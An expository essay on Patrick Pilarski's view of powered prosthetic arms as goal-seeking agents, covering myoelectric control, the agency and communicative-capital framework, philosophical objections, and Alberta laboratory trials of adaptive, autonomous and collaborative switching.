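# Patrick Pilarski's view of prosthetic devices as goal-seeking agents

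## The claim, and the control problem it answers

Patrick Pilarski, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Alberta, argues that engineers and wearers should treat a powered artificial arm as an agent, meaning a system that senses, acts, persists over time and improves with respect to a goal. Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017). They hypothesize that it is useful to consider a prosthesis an autonomous goal-seeking system, and that person and device will gain most when each models the other as a goal-seeking system. The wearer would think of the arm as something that learns and pursues goals, and the arm's software would model what the wearer is trying to do. Pilarski and colleagues are proposing both a way to design arms (build them to have goals) and a way to think about them (describe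 even fairly simple ones as agents), and they move between the two proposals without saying so. A trial in which a learning arm performs well supports the design proposal, but it does not by itself show that anyone needed to describe the arm as an agent in order to build it.

According to his University of Alberta staff page, *Patrick Pilarski, PhD, BASc, ICD.D*, Pilarski is a professor of physical medicine and rehabilitation, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and co-leads the BLINC Lab, which develops bionic limbs. He co-founded the Edmonton office of the AI company DeepMind in 2017 and helped lead it until 2023. His main co-authors on the view of prostheses as agents are Richard Sutton, who supervised his postdoctoral work and co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Kory Mathewson, who began working on the project at Alberta and later moved to DeepMind.

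### Many joints, few signals

Most powered prosthetic arms use myoelectric control, in which electrical signals (EMG) from the wearer's remaining muscles drive the motors. Metal electrodes sit inside the socket, the rigid shell that fits over what is left of the limb. When a muscle under an electrode contracts, the voltage at the skin changes. The arm's electronics amplify and filter that change, then turn it into a motor command.

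Few such signals are available. In the textbook chapter *Upper and Lower Limb Robotic Prostheses*, Pilarski and Hebert (2017) describe someone who has lost an arm above the elbow or at the shoulder. Only one or two regions of muscle may still produce distinct signals, but this person would like a motorised elbow, a wrist that both flexes and rotates, and a hand with several grips. The higher the amputation, the more joints the device has to replace and the fewer muscles remain to control them. Better hardware does not help with this and can make it worse. Hands with more than two dozen grasp patterns were already on sale in 2017, and many users left functions unused because the controls were too complicated.

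Little information flows from the arm back to the wearer. Wearers see the arm move, hear its motors, and feel vibration and twisting forces through the socket. Commercial arms of that period gave almost no deliberate sensory feedback, so people had to watch the hand even during simple tasks. In *Learning to Partner*, a doctoral thesis from Pilarski's group, Parker (2024) still described feedback of any kind as not widely available in commercial devices.

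The older studies that Pilarski and Hebert collect put rejection of electrically powered arms at 25 to 50 percent, though one 1986 study of injured workers found that 83 percent accepted theirs. These figures describe old hardware and do not separate poor control from other reasons for rejection. People who stopped using their prostheses complained of poor control and missing sensation, but also of weight, discomfort, fragility and price. A better controller can help with the first two complaints, but it will not make the arm lighter, and almost everyone rejects a device with a badly fitting socket, however good its software is.

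### Two controllers, and a cup

The two usual answers to the shortage of signals are proportional control with sequential switching, and pattern recognition. *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships*, a 2024 conference paper by Dawson, Parker and colleagues, expresses each as a one-line formula, which makes the difference easy to see.

Proportional control with sequential switching is

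$$a_t \leftarrow f(\vec{x}_t \mid j_t)$$

Here $\vec{x}_t$ stands for the muscle signals at time $t$, $j_t$ for the joint that is currently active, and $a_t$ for the speed the controller sends to that joint's motor. The function $f$ is fixed. The electronics take signals from two opposing muscles, such as the biceps and triceps, flip the negative swings to positive, average each signal, and compare the result with a threshold. Above the threshold, a harder contraction produces a faster movement. The two muscles drive the joint in opposite directions. To change $j_t$, the wearer either tenses both muscles at once (a co-contraction), presses a button, or pulls a cable, and the controller steps to the next joint on a list. A clinician sets all this up, and it stays the same until the next visit.

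Suppose the list runs elbow, wrist, hand, and then back to elbow, and the wearer wants a drink from a cup on the table.

1. With the elbow active, the wearer brings the forearm to the height of the cup.
2. A co-contraction makes the wrist active, and the wearer turns the hand to face the cup.
3. Another co-contraction activates the hand, which opens and then closes on the cup.
4. One more returns control to the elbow for the lift, and one more to the wrist for the tilt.
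5. Putting the cup down needs the elbow again, which is now two steps away, because the list passes through the hand first.
6. Letting go needs the hand, which is another two steps.

One drink therefore takes eight switches. The wearer also has to remember which joint is active, since the biceps contraction that raises the forearm in one mode may, in another, open a hand that is holding a full cup. Some arms can beep or buzz at each switch, but Dawson and colleagues note that people mostly use this during training and then turn it off. Because switching is tiring and the order is hard to remember, such lists usually hold three joints or fewer. Some controllers return to a default joint, often the hand, after a pause.

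Pattern recognition removes the list:

$$\vec{a}_t \leftarrow f_{\vec{w}}(\vec{x}_t)$$

The function now depends on a set of numbers $\vec{w}$, which the controller computes from examples, and no longer on the selected joint $j_t$. The controller typically uses more electrodes than proportional control does, and it uses several features of each signal besides its strength. Pilarski and Hebert describe the training routine of Coapt's Complete Control, then the only such system on the market. The wearer presses a button on the arm. The arm then runs through a set of movements, and the wearer tenses the remaining muscles in whatever way feels right for each one. The controller computes $\vec{w}$ from these labelled examples, which takes a minute or two according to Dawson and colleagues. It then matches each incoming pattern to the movement that pattern most resembles.

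This makes control easier for the person with the cup, who can now turn the wrist by tensing the muscles as if to turn it, without co-contracting first. *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022) cites randomised clinical trials in which pattern recognition beat conventional control on standard tasks. But the controller still usually moves one joint at a time, and although it can sometimes tell five or six joints apart, two or three is more common. Because $\vec{w}$ is fixed after training, the wearer has to retrain the controller when tired muscles or shifting electrodes make the patterns drift from the examples. This can happen anywhere from a few times a day to a few times a month. The classifier also receives only muscle signals and no information about the cup, so a thousand identical reaches to the same table don't change it.

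Another way to ease the control problem, without treating the arm as an agent, is to increase the number of signals that pass between wearer and device. In targeted reinnervation, surgeons reroute the nerves that once served the hand into spare muscle, which amplifies their signals for the electrodes to read. Pilarski's own laboratory is pursuing this approach too. In an interview with Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, he described plans to anchor arms directly to bone and rewire nerves so that more signals can pass in both directions. The case for agents rests on a guess by Pilarski and colleagues that the number of joints, and the amount of data an arm gathers about its wearer and surroundings, will keep growing faster than the number of commands a person can send. If so, the device has to make some of the decisions about what to move. Mathewson and colleagues add that some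 autonomy already helps in a limited way, since it lets an arm move several joints together while the wearer sends no more signals than before.

### Agent, reward, prediction

The vocabulary of the proposal comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each moment the agent receives some description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it tries things and shifts towards whatever brings more reward over time. A movement that brings no reward now may lead to a good deal later, so many such agents also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come from their current situation.

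Pattern recognition, by contrast, learns from labelled examples, so the controller has the right answer for each one. A reward carries much less information, but a wearer can give it at any time and for almost anything, including behaviour that nobody thought to demonstrate. In the Amii interview, Pilarski compares teaching by reward to training a puppy, and mentions people who taught a robotic limb by telling it yes or no as it moved. In this setting, a goal is a reward that the arm's software tries to maximise.

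The same mathematics can forecast signals unrelated to reward. A general value function is a learned forecast of how much of some signal will arrive in the near future, such as how much the hand motor will run over the next few seconds. The arm can compare this forecast with what happens and correct it continually during ordinary use, without a training session. Adaptive switching is a controller that uses such forecasts to predict which joint the wearer will want next and reorders the list of joints accordingly.

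The Alberta group has worked on both prediction and goal-seeking, but the two do not support the claim equally. An arm can forecast its wearer's next move without having a reward to maximise. Dawson and colleagues allow that the error a forecasting controller learns to reduce may stand in for part of a goal it shares with the wearer. They are more confident about arms that learn from an external reward, and say one can well think of these arms as partners that represent a goal and make decisions based on it.

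### How the proposal developed

Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson (2015) introduced the claim in *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents*, a four-page paper for a workshop in Singapore that August. They also introduced the term communicative capital for the shared conventions, models and predictions that person and device build up by working together. Pilarski and Sutton (2016) added a five-level scale of agency in the slides for a talk, *Building Communicative Capital during Human-Machine Collaboration*. By agency they mean the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals. Among the questions they left open was whether anyone can prove that large numbers of predictions are useful.

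In the 2017 report, Pilarski and five co-authors turned the idea into a framework. They proposed that the two partners' combined agency limits their capacity, meaning how well they can perform a task on a chosen measure. They also sorted existing prosthetic controllers by how much agency each one has. They said the central hypothesis still needed to be tested, and listed questions that a proper test would have to settle, starting with how to measure agency.

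Mathewson became first author of the journal version, which appeared online in November 2022. It acknowledges that treating a prosthesis as an agent "is not a common perspective", and it puts more emphasis on agency shared by person and machine. The 2017 text claimed that the most a wearer and arm can achieve together "strictly increases" when the arm seeks goals and the wearer thinks of it as goal-seeking. The journal version drops "strictly" and adds that partners who interfere with each other can achieve less than the sum of what each could do alone. A new limitations section covers safety, the alignment of the arm's goals with the wearer's, the mental effort of keeping track of a changing device, and the risk that people lose patience with one that learns slowly.

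In a 2024 paper, Dawson and colleagues applied the psychological concept of "joint action" to prosthetic controllers. Psychologists use the term for two or more partners who coordinate in space and time to change their shared surroundings, as when two people carry a sofa. Parker, the second author, recounts in his thesis how he came across the concept at a symposium and took it back to the laboratory. The team checked three controllers against a published list of the hallmarks of joint action between humans: proportional control, pattern recognition and adaptive switching. They classed proportional control as ordinary tool use. The two learning controllers might qualify, depending on how one defines the shared goal, but each lacks something that the full definition requires. The team reached these verdicts by discussion and ran no trial. They recommended better signalling between the partners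 and stronger prediction on both sides. They did not compare arms that learn from reward, which are the clearest case of the goal-seeking agents in the 2015 title.

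## The conceptual argument: levels of agency and shared knowledge

The case for goal-seeking arms starts by defining agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals, a definition broad enough to include machines. Pilarski and colleagues compare it with the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, in which an agent is "capable of deliberation about personal goals". The resemblance is only partial, because their definition does not require deliberation and treats agency as a matter of degree, which allows a device to have a small amount of it.

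They then list five attributes of agency. Either partner, wearer or arm, can have them, in different combinations.

1. It is a mechanism, and responds to a given input in a fixed way. A body-powered prosthesis does this, and so does an arm under proportional control.
2. It adapts, so that experience changes it in a lasting way. A pattern-recognition controller adapts in scheduled training sessions, while adaptive switching adapts during use.
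3. It has a goal, meaning that it tries to maximise some measure of its own situation, such as reward. With the arms on sale, only the wearer has this attribute. A laboratory arm that learns from its wearer's approval has it too.
4. It models the other partner as adapting, and changes its own signals to suit. People who know that a pattern-recognition controller is learning from their contractions get better at giving it clear examples.
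5. It models the other partner as having a goal. A wearer does this when training an arm by reward and thinking of it as something that is trying to earn approval.

In the prosthetic examples of the last two attributes, the person models the device. Pilarski and colleagues take their examples of machines that infer a human partner's goal from outside prosthetics: a humanoid robot that helps someone assemble a toy, and virtual robots that work out a person's aim from their movements. The nearest prosthetic equivalents were controllers that forecast the wearer's next movement but not its purpose. Their hypothesis requires each partner to model the other as goal-seeking, but in 2017 hardly any prosthetic work had shown an arm modelling its wearer this way.

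### From agency to capacity

The framework links agency to capacity through a curve called the capacity function. Each measure of performance has its own curve, which runs from the pair's total agency to the best result the pair could ever reach on that measure. Pilarski and colleagues draw this rather than write it, but in symbols it is

$$C^{\max}_m = f_m(A_{\text{wearer}} + A_{\text{arm}})$$

where $m$ is the measure (say, the time needed to move a set of blocks), $f_m$ is its capacity function and $A$ stands for an amount of agency. $C^{\max}_m$ is the maximum capacity. Realised capacity is what the pair can manage at present, and it usually falls short. The same pair also sits on several curves at once, for instance one for everyday tasks, one for how much attention the arm demands, and one for embodiment. Progress along them can be uneven. Someone may pick up new tasks quickly and take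 much longer to stop watching the hand.

Communicative capital closes the gap between realised and maximum capacity. It can form only if at least one partner can adapt. With a fixed arm, only the wearer can build it, for example by learning what the sound and vibration of the motors mean. Building it takes effort, which is why Pilarski and colleagues call it capital. Training a pattern-recognition controller is like stopping a conversation to define a term, a delay that saves time later. Some of the effort never ends, as when a wearer has to keep making movements more distinct than they would otherwise be so that the arm can recognise them. In return, a small signal comes to convey a lot of information, though the receiver has to interpret it and may do so wrongly.

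Pilarski and colleagues sketch how a pair with goals on both sides could build such conventions from almost nothing.

1. At first the wearer can only signal approval or disapproval. No other signal has an agreed meaning.
2. From these rewards the arm learns to estimate how much approval is on the way, using the wearer's face, posture and tone of voice. A frown can now correct it, and the wearer no longer has to reward each movement by hand.
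3. The wearer uses those reactions to teach simple commands, such as a pointing gesture or a cue to change joints.
4. The two combine the commands into shorthand. One cue might come to stand for the whole reach, grasp and lift of a cup.

The 2017 text presents this as an example of the full life-cycle of training an assistive machine. In the 2022 journal version, Mathewson and colleagues call it "hypothetical", which is the better word because even the step from reward to reading faces would require a camera or microphone pointed at the wearer, which prosthetic arms do not normally have.

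### The arm's own goals, and the guide dog

The most immediate goal proposed for the arm in the 2017 report is to win the wearer's approval, which the wearer could give through the ordinary controls or a dedicated reward channel. The arm might also start with its own goals of keeping its motors from overheating and its battery from running flat. The wearer's directions can override these, and the arm should align its behaviour with the wearer's goals as it learns them. Pilarski and colleagues envisage the arm as something like an assistant in a company.

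These are modest goals, and a simple thermal cut-out already serves one of them without learning. A learning arm could also learn when each goal matters, for example that its wearer will accept a slower elbow in the afternoon to have charge left for dinner. The journal version no longer mentions the motors and the battery, and leaves the alignment of goals to future work.

Pilarski and colleagues use the guide dog as an example of an assistive agent that people already accept. A guide dog must be willing to disobey an instruction when it perceives a danger, so the dog and owner trade the leading role from moment to moment. A dog that is too obedient is considered a failure. Both partners need training. The dog learns to tug slightly on walks, which most owners train their dogs not to do, and the future owner learns the exact vocabulary the dog understands and what to expect in response. An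 instructor who knows both is crucial to the match. Parker, who wrote the journal version's passage on guide dogs, compares the dog with a cane in his thesis. Both help a person with impaired sight, but the dog also takes responsibility when it has information that the person lacks.

That condition limits what the analogy would justify in an arm. A dog can see the kerb that its owner can't. The wearer of an arm can usually see the cup, the table and whoever is standing nearby, while the arm usually has no camera. The arm can have better information than the wearer about its own state, such as the heat of a motor, the charge in the battery or the load on the gripper. By the same standard, it might refuse to drive an overheating motor, or to open the hand while carrying something in mid-air. To refuse a command because of something in the room, it would need sensors that detect what the wearer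 misses.

The analogy also conflicts with the wearer's ability to override the arm's goals, because a guide dog is valuable partly for its willingness to refuse some directions. An arm cannot both obey and refuse the same command, and Pilarski and colleagues do not say which commands, if any, an arm should be able to refuse. The choice matters because an arm that cuts power to save a motor while its wearer is gripping a handrail would endanger the wearer. If an arm refuses a command, the wearer also can't remove it as easily as a guide dog's owner can let go of the harness.

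### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims: that prosthetic arms should be built as agents, that they should be thought of as agents, and that prostheses already are agents. Pilarski and colleagues treat the first two as one in their hypothesis, which is that a prosthesis should be an agent, "i.e." that it is useful to consider it one.

The claim that prostheses are agents is the easiest part of the argument to accept and the least informative, because if being a mechanism is one of the attributes of agency, even a body-powered prosthesis has a place on the scale.

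The claim that it helps to think of prosthetic devices as agents is a claim about people. It has some support, since wearers who know that a controller learns tend to teach it better, but they benefit from knowing that it learns and don't need to credit it with a goal. A direct test would give everyone the same arm and tell only some of them that it learns, or that it has goals. Both versions of the paper call for experiments that vary the agency of each partner, and suggest two methods. One is to take away some of the wearer's senses or control options so that the arm's contribution is easier to see. The other is a Wizard-of-Oz trial, in which a hidden person stands in for a more capable machine than anyone can yet build. Neither method isolates the effect of what the wearer believes. In his 2019 slides, *The Role of Predictions in Human-Prosthesis Joint Action*, Pilarski also asks, without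 answering, whether it is useful to view what a person and prosthesis do as joint action.

The journal version of the paper puts more emphasis on building arms as agents than the 2017 report did. The first conclusion of the 2017 report is that "thinking of" a device as a goal-seeking agent clarifies the possibilities for interaction, whereas in the journal version it is that "designing" devices as goal-seeking agents improves those possibilities. Mathewson and colleagues also changed their names for the wearer and arm from "director" and "assistant" to "human" and "machine", and dropped a long comparison with split-brain patients.

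### Adding up agency

The capacity function takes a sum as its input, but nobody has a unit for the quantities being added. Pilarski and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking whether agency varies smoothly on a measurable scale or comes in blocks that one can add and remove but not measure. They also ask whether an experimenter could ever precisely control the amount of agency. The journal version allows for both kinds of quantity but still uses a sum as the function's input.

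Two arms' agency can be compared without a unit of measurement when one has everything the other has and more. An arm that adapts and has a goal, for example, has more agency than one that only adapts. But the schema gives no way to rank an arm that pursues a reward and knows little about its wearer against one that predicts its wearer's behavior well and has no goal. The two kinds of learning arm that the Alberta group has built differ in roughly this way.

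The arm's agency and the wearer's agency also depend on each other. When an arm gains the ability to adapt, a wearer who notices begins to model it as adapting, which counts as extra agency for the wearer. Pilarski and colleagues see this as a benefit, but it complicates experiments because changing the arm changes the agency of both arm and wearer. Not telling wearers which kind of arm they have would help, though it would also remove one of the effects the theory predicts.

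The rest of the argument depends on the shape of the curve. To say that a pair can achieve more than the sum of what each could do alone is to say that

$$f_m(A_{\text{wearer}} + A_{\text{arm}}) > f_m(A_{\text{wearer}}) + f_m(A_{\text{arm}})$$

A curve that starts at zero has this property if it gets steeper, but not if it levels off. Pilarski and colleagues illustrate the result with a curve they call arbitrary, so the picture shows what they expect but isn't evidence for it.

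The 2017 claim that goal-seeking "strictly increases" maximum capacity requires only a curve that always rises. Mathewson and colleagues keep the claim without the "strictly" and concede that partners can interfere with each other. This concession was not entirely new, since the 2017 report had already listed "maladaptation, oscillation, or divergence" as problems for experimenters to watch for. It may not go far enough. Wearers will want to know whether a goal-seeking arm is better than a fixed one, and an arm that keeps switching to the wrong joint could leave its wearer worse off, which is impossible if the curve always rises.

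The framework is compatible with such a result, because a disappointing trial may just mean that the partners have not yet built enough communicative capital to reach their maximum. This makes claims about maximum capacity very hard to refute, especially as Pilarski and colleagues accept that in some cases nobody will be able to define the maximum. Claims about realised capacity after a given number of hours of practice are much easier to test. Mathewson and colleagues suggest one way to measure communicative capital: where people look while using an arm may show how well they can predict it, and so how much capital has built up on the human side.

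### Joint action as a checklist

The 2024 analysis by Dawson and colleagues avoids the sum by asking which features of partnership a controller has. They take their checklist from a 2010 account of joint action by Vesper and colleagues. The checklist requires at least two partners, each with its own task, and a shared goal. It then lists four hallmarks. Each partner represents its own task and the shared goal, monitors what is going on (including its own actions and the other's), and predicts its own or its partner's actions. The partners also use coordination smoothers, which are anything else that helps them coordinate, such as exaggerated movements or signals.

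Dawson and colleagues take it that the human represents, monitors and predicts with all three controllers. The machine side varies.

| Hallmark | Proportional control | Pattern recognition | Adaptive switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | None | Possibly, if the goal is only a movement | Possibly, including some goals that involve objects |
| Monitoring | Muscle signals | Muscle signals | Muscle signals, joint positions, load on the gripper |
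| Prediction | None | The movement the wearer intends | The joint the wearer will want next |
| Coordination smoothers | Can signal a switch | Steadies its output; exchanges signals during training | Signals a switch; freezes the list while the wearer chooses; keeps improving its forecasts |
| Verdict | Tool use | Arguable, but incomplete | Arguable, but incomplete |

None of the three controllers predicts its own actions. A pattern-recognition controller may well represent the goal of making the movement that a pattern of muscle signals stands for, but not the goal of picking up a cup. Adaptive switching does a little better, because joint positions and gripper load may help it infer where objects are, but it probably can't handle a longer task such as folding a towel.

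So the same controller can count as a partner under one description of the task but not under another. Dawson and colleagues say that whether joint action is really occurring is perhaps less important than the design advice the comparison produces. That advice is sensible, such as the suggestion to let wearers tell a pattern-recognition controller whether its guesses were right, so that it makes fewer mistakes over time. But an engineer could adopt this suggestion without taking a view on whether the prosthesis is a partner, so the checklist is more useful as a source of design ideas than as evidence that prostheses are partners.

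### Tool or partner

The published objections to calling machines partners mostly concern machines in general, but they also apply to prosthetic arms. In *Interacting with Machines*, the philosophers Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) classify human-machine interaction by whether the two share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine may do. An arm that serves its wearer's goal in ways that nobody fully programmed would count as "cooperation", which they accept as a weak form of partnership. They do not extend the stronger term, social partnership, to anything that people could not treat as an end in itself. Autonomy is not enough, since badgers are autonomous without being our partners. Nor is it enough that a machine feels like a partner to its user, because Schmidt and Loidolt judge partnership by what the machine is.

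Schmidt and Loidolt also object to the concept of joint action that robotics has borrowed. It defines acting together by the content of each side's intentions, which a computer can represent. Rival accounts require commitment, feeling or a distinctive way of intending something as a "we", and Schmidt and Loidolt think all of these depend on conscious experience. They call the version that fits robots "impoverished" and list Vesper and colleagues among its sources. If Schmidt and Loidolt are right, a controller that passed every item on the checklist would still be a partner only in the weak sense.

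Pilarski and colleagues can accept most of this, since their hypothesis concerns usefulness and needs only weak partnership. The guide dog is a harder case for them. Schmidt and Loidolt allow that people can partner with working animals, and suggest that an animal's life can be an end in itself. A person may trust a guide dog partly for that reason and partly because of its training, whereas trust in a prosthetic arm could rest only on the arm's training.

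Another criticism concerns whose goals the machine serves. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a machine may have considerable freedom over means, but that its ends are always chosen by at least one human, whose interests may differ from the user's. Their main concern is AI "co-workers" that an employer owns. By the same argument, a prosthetic arm's "own" goal of protecting its motors is really a goal that the manufacturer gave it. The manufacturer may have chosen that goal for the wearer's sake or to reduce warranty repairs, and calling it the arm's own makes the manufacturer's choice harder to see.

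*Instrumental Robots*, a 2020 paper, argues that a person working with a robot can be described as simply using it. Its example is a passenger supervising a self-driving car. We could say that passenger and car each intend that they drive home together, or that the car intends to reach the destination and the passenger intends to use the car to get there. The car does its job just as well under the second description. The same goes for a prosthetic arm that switches to the right joint at the right moment. If the wearer can be described as simply using the arm, then calling it a partner is justified only if doing so leads to better designs or better training.

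*Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* (Schofield, Battraw and colleagues, 2021), which Pilarski and Parker co-wrote, is the closest thing to a reply from Pilarski's side. The paper begins with people's tendency to blame machines for errors, which grows as the machines become more autonomous. Yet people readily accept autonomy in their own bodies, where control loops outside awareness coordinate the muscles. Schofield and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for machines that cooperate with their users and that users experience as part of themselves.

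Embodied cooperation offers a way to avoid choosing between tool and partner, but it conflicts with the original hypothesis. The 2017 hypothesis was that the wearer and the arm would gain most when the wearer thought of the arm as a separate system with goals, whereas embodied cooperation works when the wearer stops experiencing the arm as separate. Parker responds with the example of a skilled rider, who can feel at one with a favourite horse. Riders can feel this unity while still treating the horse as another creature, so the two attitudes are compatible in principle. But the horse, unlike the prosthetic arm, is not meant to replace a missing part of the body.

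## Laboratory trials of arms that predict and pursue goals

The learning arms built at Alberta range from ones that only order a list of joints to ones that choose the movements themselves. Most people who tried them had two intact arms and controlled a robot arm mounted on a table. Most of the controllers use the same forecasting method, the general value function.

### How an arm forecasts

In adaptive switching the software keeps one forecast for each joint. Twenty times a second it records a signal $Z$ for every joint, 1 if the joint is moving and 0 if it isn't. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016), in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions*, define the forecast $P_t$ as an estimate of how much of this signal is still to come if the user goes on behaving in a given way:

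$$P_t = \vec{w}\cdot\vec{\phi}_t \approx \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{t+1} + \gamma Z_{t+2} + \gamma^2 Z_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the forecast extends. At 0.9, the forecast covers roughly the next ten steps, or half a second. The vector $\vec{\phi}_t$ describes the arm's current state. The software builds it by dividing the range of each joint's angle and speed into coarse bins and marking the combinations of bins that the arm is in. The forecast is the sum of the weights in $\vec{w}$ that belong to the marked combinations.

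After each step the software compares its old forecast with what happened plus its new forecast. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = Z_{t+1} + \gamma P_{t+1} - P_t, \qquad \vec{w} \leftarrow \vec{w} + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\vec{e}_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\vec{e}_t$ is a fading record of recent situations, so the correction also applies to the situations that led up to this one.

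One example is the forecast for the hand as someone reaches for a cup. The example uses illustrative numbers, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and a single weight for each position of the arm.

1. The forearm is just below the cup, and the forecast for the hand is 2.0.
2. One step later the forearm is level with the cup. The hand has not moved, so $Z = 0$, but earlier reaches have left a forecast of 3.0 for this position.
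3. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 3.0 - 2.0 = 0.7$.
4. The weight for the lower position rises by $0.1 \times 0.7$, from 2.0 to 2.07.
5. If the record of the position before that has faded to 0.81, its weight rises too, by about 0.06.

The forecast improved before the hand did anything, because the software learned from its own later estimate. If the forecast at cup height had been only 1.0, the error would have been $-1.1$ and the weight would have dropped to 1.89.

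### Adaptive switching: the arm ranks, the user chooses

When the user signals a switch, the controller offers the joint with the highest forecast first, then the next highest. The user can accept the suggestion or keep switching, and no joint moves without a command.

In *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control*, Edwards, Dawson and colleagues (2016) compared adaptive switching with a fixed list in two experiments. In the first, one person with an above-elbow amputation and one person without an amputation repeated a simple sequence for three minutes at a time. They opened and closed the hand on one side of the table, swung the arm across, waved the wrist, and swung back. Each did three trials with each controller. Edwards (2016) reports in *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching*, a master's thesis from Pilarski's group, that each participant saved about 20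 seconds per trial, or 11 percent, with adaptive switching. After the first few switches, a single switch was usually enough to reach the right joint. The participant with an amputation normally used a body-powered arm and had never tried myoelectric control. This person switched joints using a signal from a muscle in the intact arm, which avoids the tiring co-contraction many wearers must use.

The second experiment used the Bento Arm, a robot arm with human proportions and five joints that the Alberta laboratory designed. Three people without amputations moved five rubber balls over a divider, five times per trial, and did three trials with each controller. The averages per trial were:

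| User | Switches, fixed → adaptive | Minutes spent switching | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 463 → 337 | 6.5 → 4.9 | 13.4 → 11.9 |
| First newcomer | 528 → 359 | 11.0 → 9.8 | 13.7 → 12.6 |
| Second newcomer | 503 → 369 | 10.5 → 10.5 | 14.3 → 14.2 |

All three users made about 30 percent fewer switches, but the second newcomer saved almost no time. The newcomers tended to hesitate after a switch, and one said he was checking whether the arm had chosen correctly. The experienced user trusted the choice more and went faster. The software started every trial with no knowledge of the user or the task, and these averages include the early rounds, when it was still learning. By the fifth round, users made roughly half as many switches with adaptive switching as with the fixed list.

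Two features of the set-up probably made the method look more effective than it would be in everyday use. The fixed list had five joints, whereas clinicians usually program three or fewer, so there was more switching to save. The arm was also bolted down, so the software could use the shoulder angle to locate the hand relative to the balls. A person wearing the arm would walk and turn, and the same angle would no longer correspond to the same object. Edwards acknowledges that for the simple task somebody could have written a separate list by hand for each shoulder position. Learning makes this unnecessary and allows the list to change with the person's habits.

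The ranking of joints also began to influence the users, although they still made every choice. Edwards noticed that expert users were more likely to take the first joint offered, even when they would originally have picked another, and that they moved in repeatable ways that made them easier to predict.

### Autonomous switching: the arm switches, the user can reverse it

Even with a perfect list, the user must switch once for each change of joint. To remove that switch, Edwards and colleagues had the software predict whether the user would move the new joint or go back to the old one if it changed joints now. The signal is 1 if the user ends up moving a different joint and 0 if the user returns to the original. When the prediction exceeds 0.3, the arm switches, provided that it is standing still and the user has not already begun to switch. Because the prediction is about a switch that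 the user may not be making, the software needs gradient temporal-difference learning, a variant of the update that can learn about one way of behaving from data on another.

A user can train the arm to stop making an unwanted switch between joints by switching back. In the first of two small experiments, an experienced user without an amputation worked the Bento Arm with a game controller, opening and closing the hand at each end of the shoulder's swing. After four visits to each end, about 70 seconds in, the arm began switching control between the shoulder and the hand by itself. The user then stopped using the hand on the right. The arm kept switching to the hand there, and the user kept switching back to the shoulder. After three such corrections, the arm stopped switching to the hand on that side.

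In the second experiment, another person without an amputation used muscle signals to do a three-minute task four times with each of four controllers: a fixed list, adaptive switching, and autonomous switching with and without a warning. The warning was a vibration on the forearm that grew as the forecast rose. In the trial that Edwards and colleagues show in detail, the arm switched automatically once without the warning and twelve times with it. Without the warning, the user was often unsure whether a switch was coming and made more mistakes. Autonomous switching with the warning reduced the number of manual switches, but the average time spent switching was about the same as with adaptive switching.

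Edwards then tested the balls-and-divider task with three people, none of whom had an amputation, for ten rounds per controller. A perfect adaptive list needs 35 switches per round.

- The first participant dropped below 35 manual switches in several rounds.
- The second saved none compared with adaptive switching, and the total number of switches went up, because the arm sometimes switched at the wrong moment.
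- The third, an expert, often needed fewer than five. With muscle signals this took about as long as adaptive switching, and with a joystick it took longer.

The third participant was the experimenter. The 2017 report on communicative capital uses these results to argue that experts realise more of a partnership's capacity, but the expert here also knew from the inside how the arm learned. This participant came to anticipate the arm, often moving the next joint before hearing the cue that announced the switch. The user in the three-minute task similarly said that the vibration mattered less once he could tell when the arm would act. These are the best evidence in the trials that people learn to predict the device while it learns to predict them.

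The other two participants also experienced unexpected switches. The arm had learned to select the hand whenever it stopped in line with a ball, but people also stop there to make fine adjustments. Going back could take four more switches. Sometimes the user resumed moving just as the arm switched, and the software counted this as acceptance, which made the arm more likely to repeat the mistake. The user's ability to reverse a switch therefore depends on noticing it in time. Edwards suggests a short delay before a movement counts as acceptance, or a camera that could tell the two situations apart.

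### Collaborative control: the arm moves joints alongside the user

A person driving one joint at a time can't move a hand along a diagonal, only in steps. Sherstan, Modayil and Pilarski (2015), in *Direct Predictive Collaborative Control of a Prosthetic Arm*, let the user drive one joint while the software moves the rest. It forecasts where each unattended joint will be a fraction of a second from now and sends it there at a speed of

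$$V = (P - \theta)\, f\, k$$

where $P$ is the forecast angle, $\theta$ the present one, $f$ the number of updates per second and $k$ a fraction that damps the movement. With a gap of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), 30 updates a second and $k = 0.1$, the joint moves at 0.3 radians per second.

The software moves the other joints only while the user is moving the selected one, so the user can stop them all by stopping that joint. The software also does not intervene for half a second after every switch.

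In *Towards Prosthetic Arms as Wearable Intelligent Robots*, Sherstan (2015), who had no amputation, tested the method only on himself. He used the Bento Arm's shoulder and elbow to steer a metal rod through an angled wire maze, 30 times without assistance and then 53 times with it. The average circuit time fell from 32.3 to 26.3 seconds, and the average number of switches fell from 15.1 to 7.83. Each circuit included ten seconds of compulsory waiting, and the remaining time fell by more than a quarter.

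Some of that gain may have come from speed alone, because the experiment limited the user's movements to 0.2 radians per second but did not limit the software's. Contact with the maze walls was common and carried no penalty. The assisted circuits all came after the unassisted ones, although Sherstan argues that he already knew the task too well for practice to explain the improvement.

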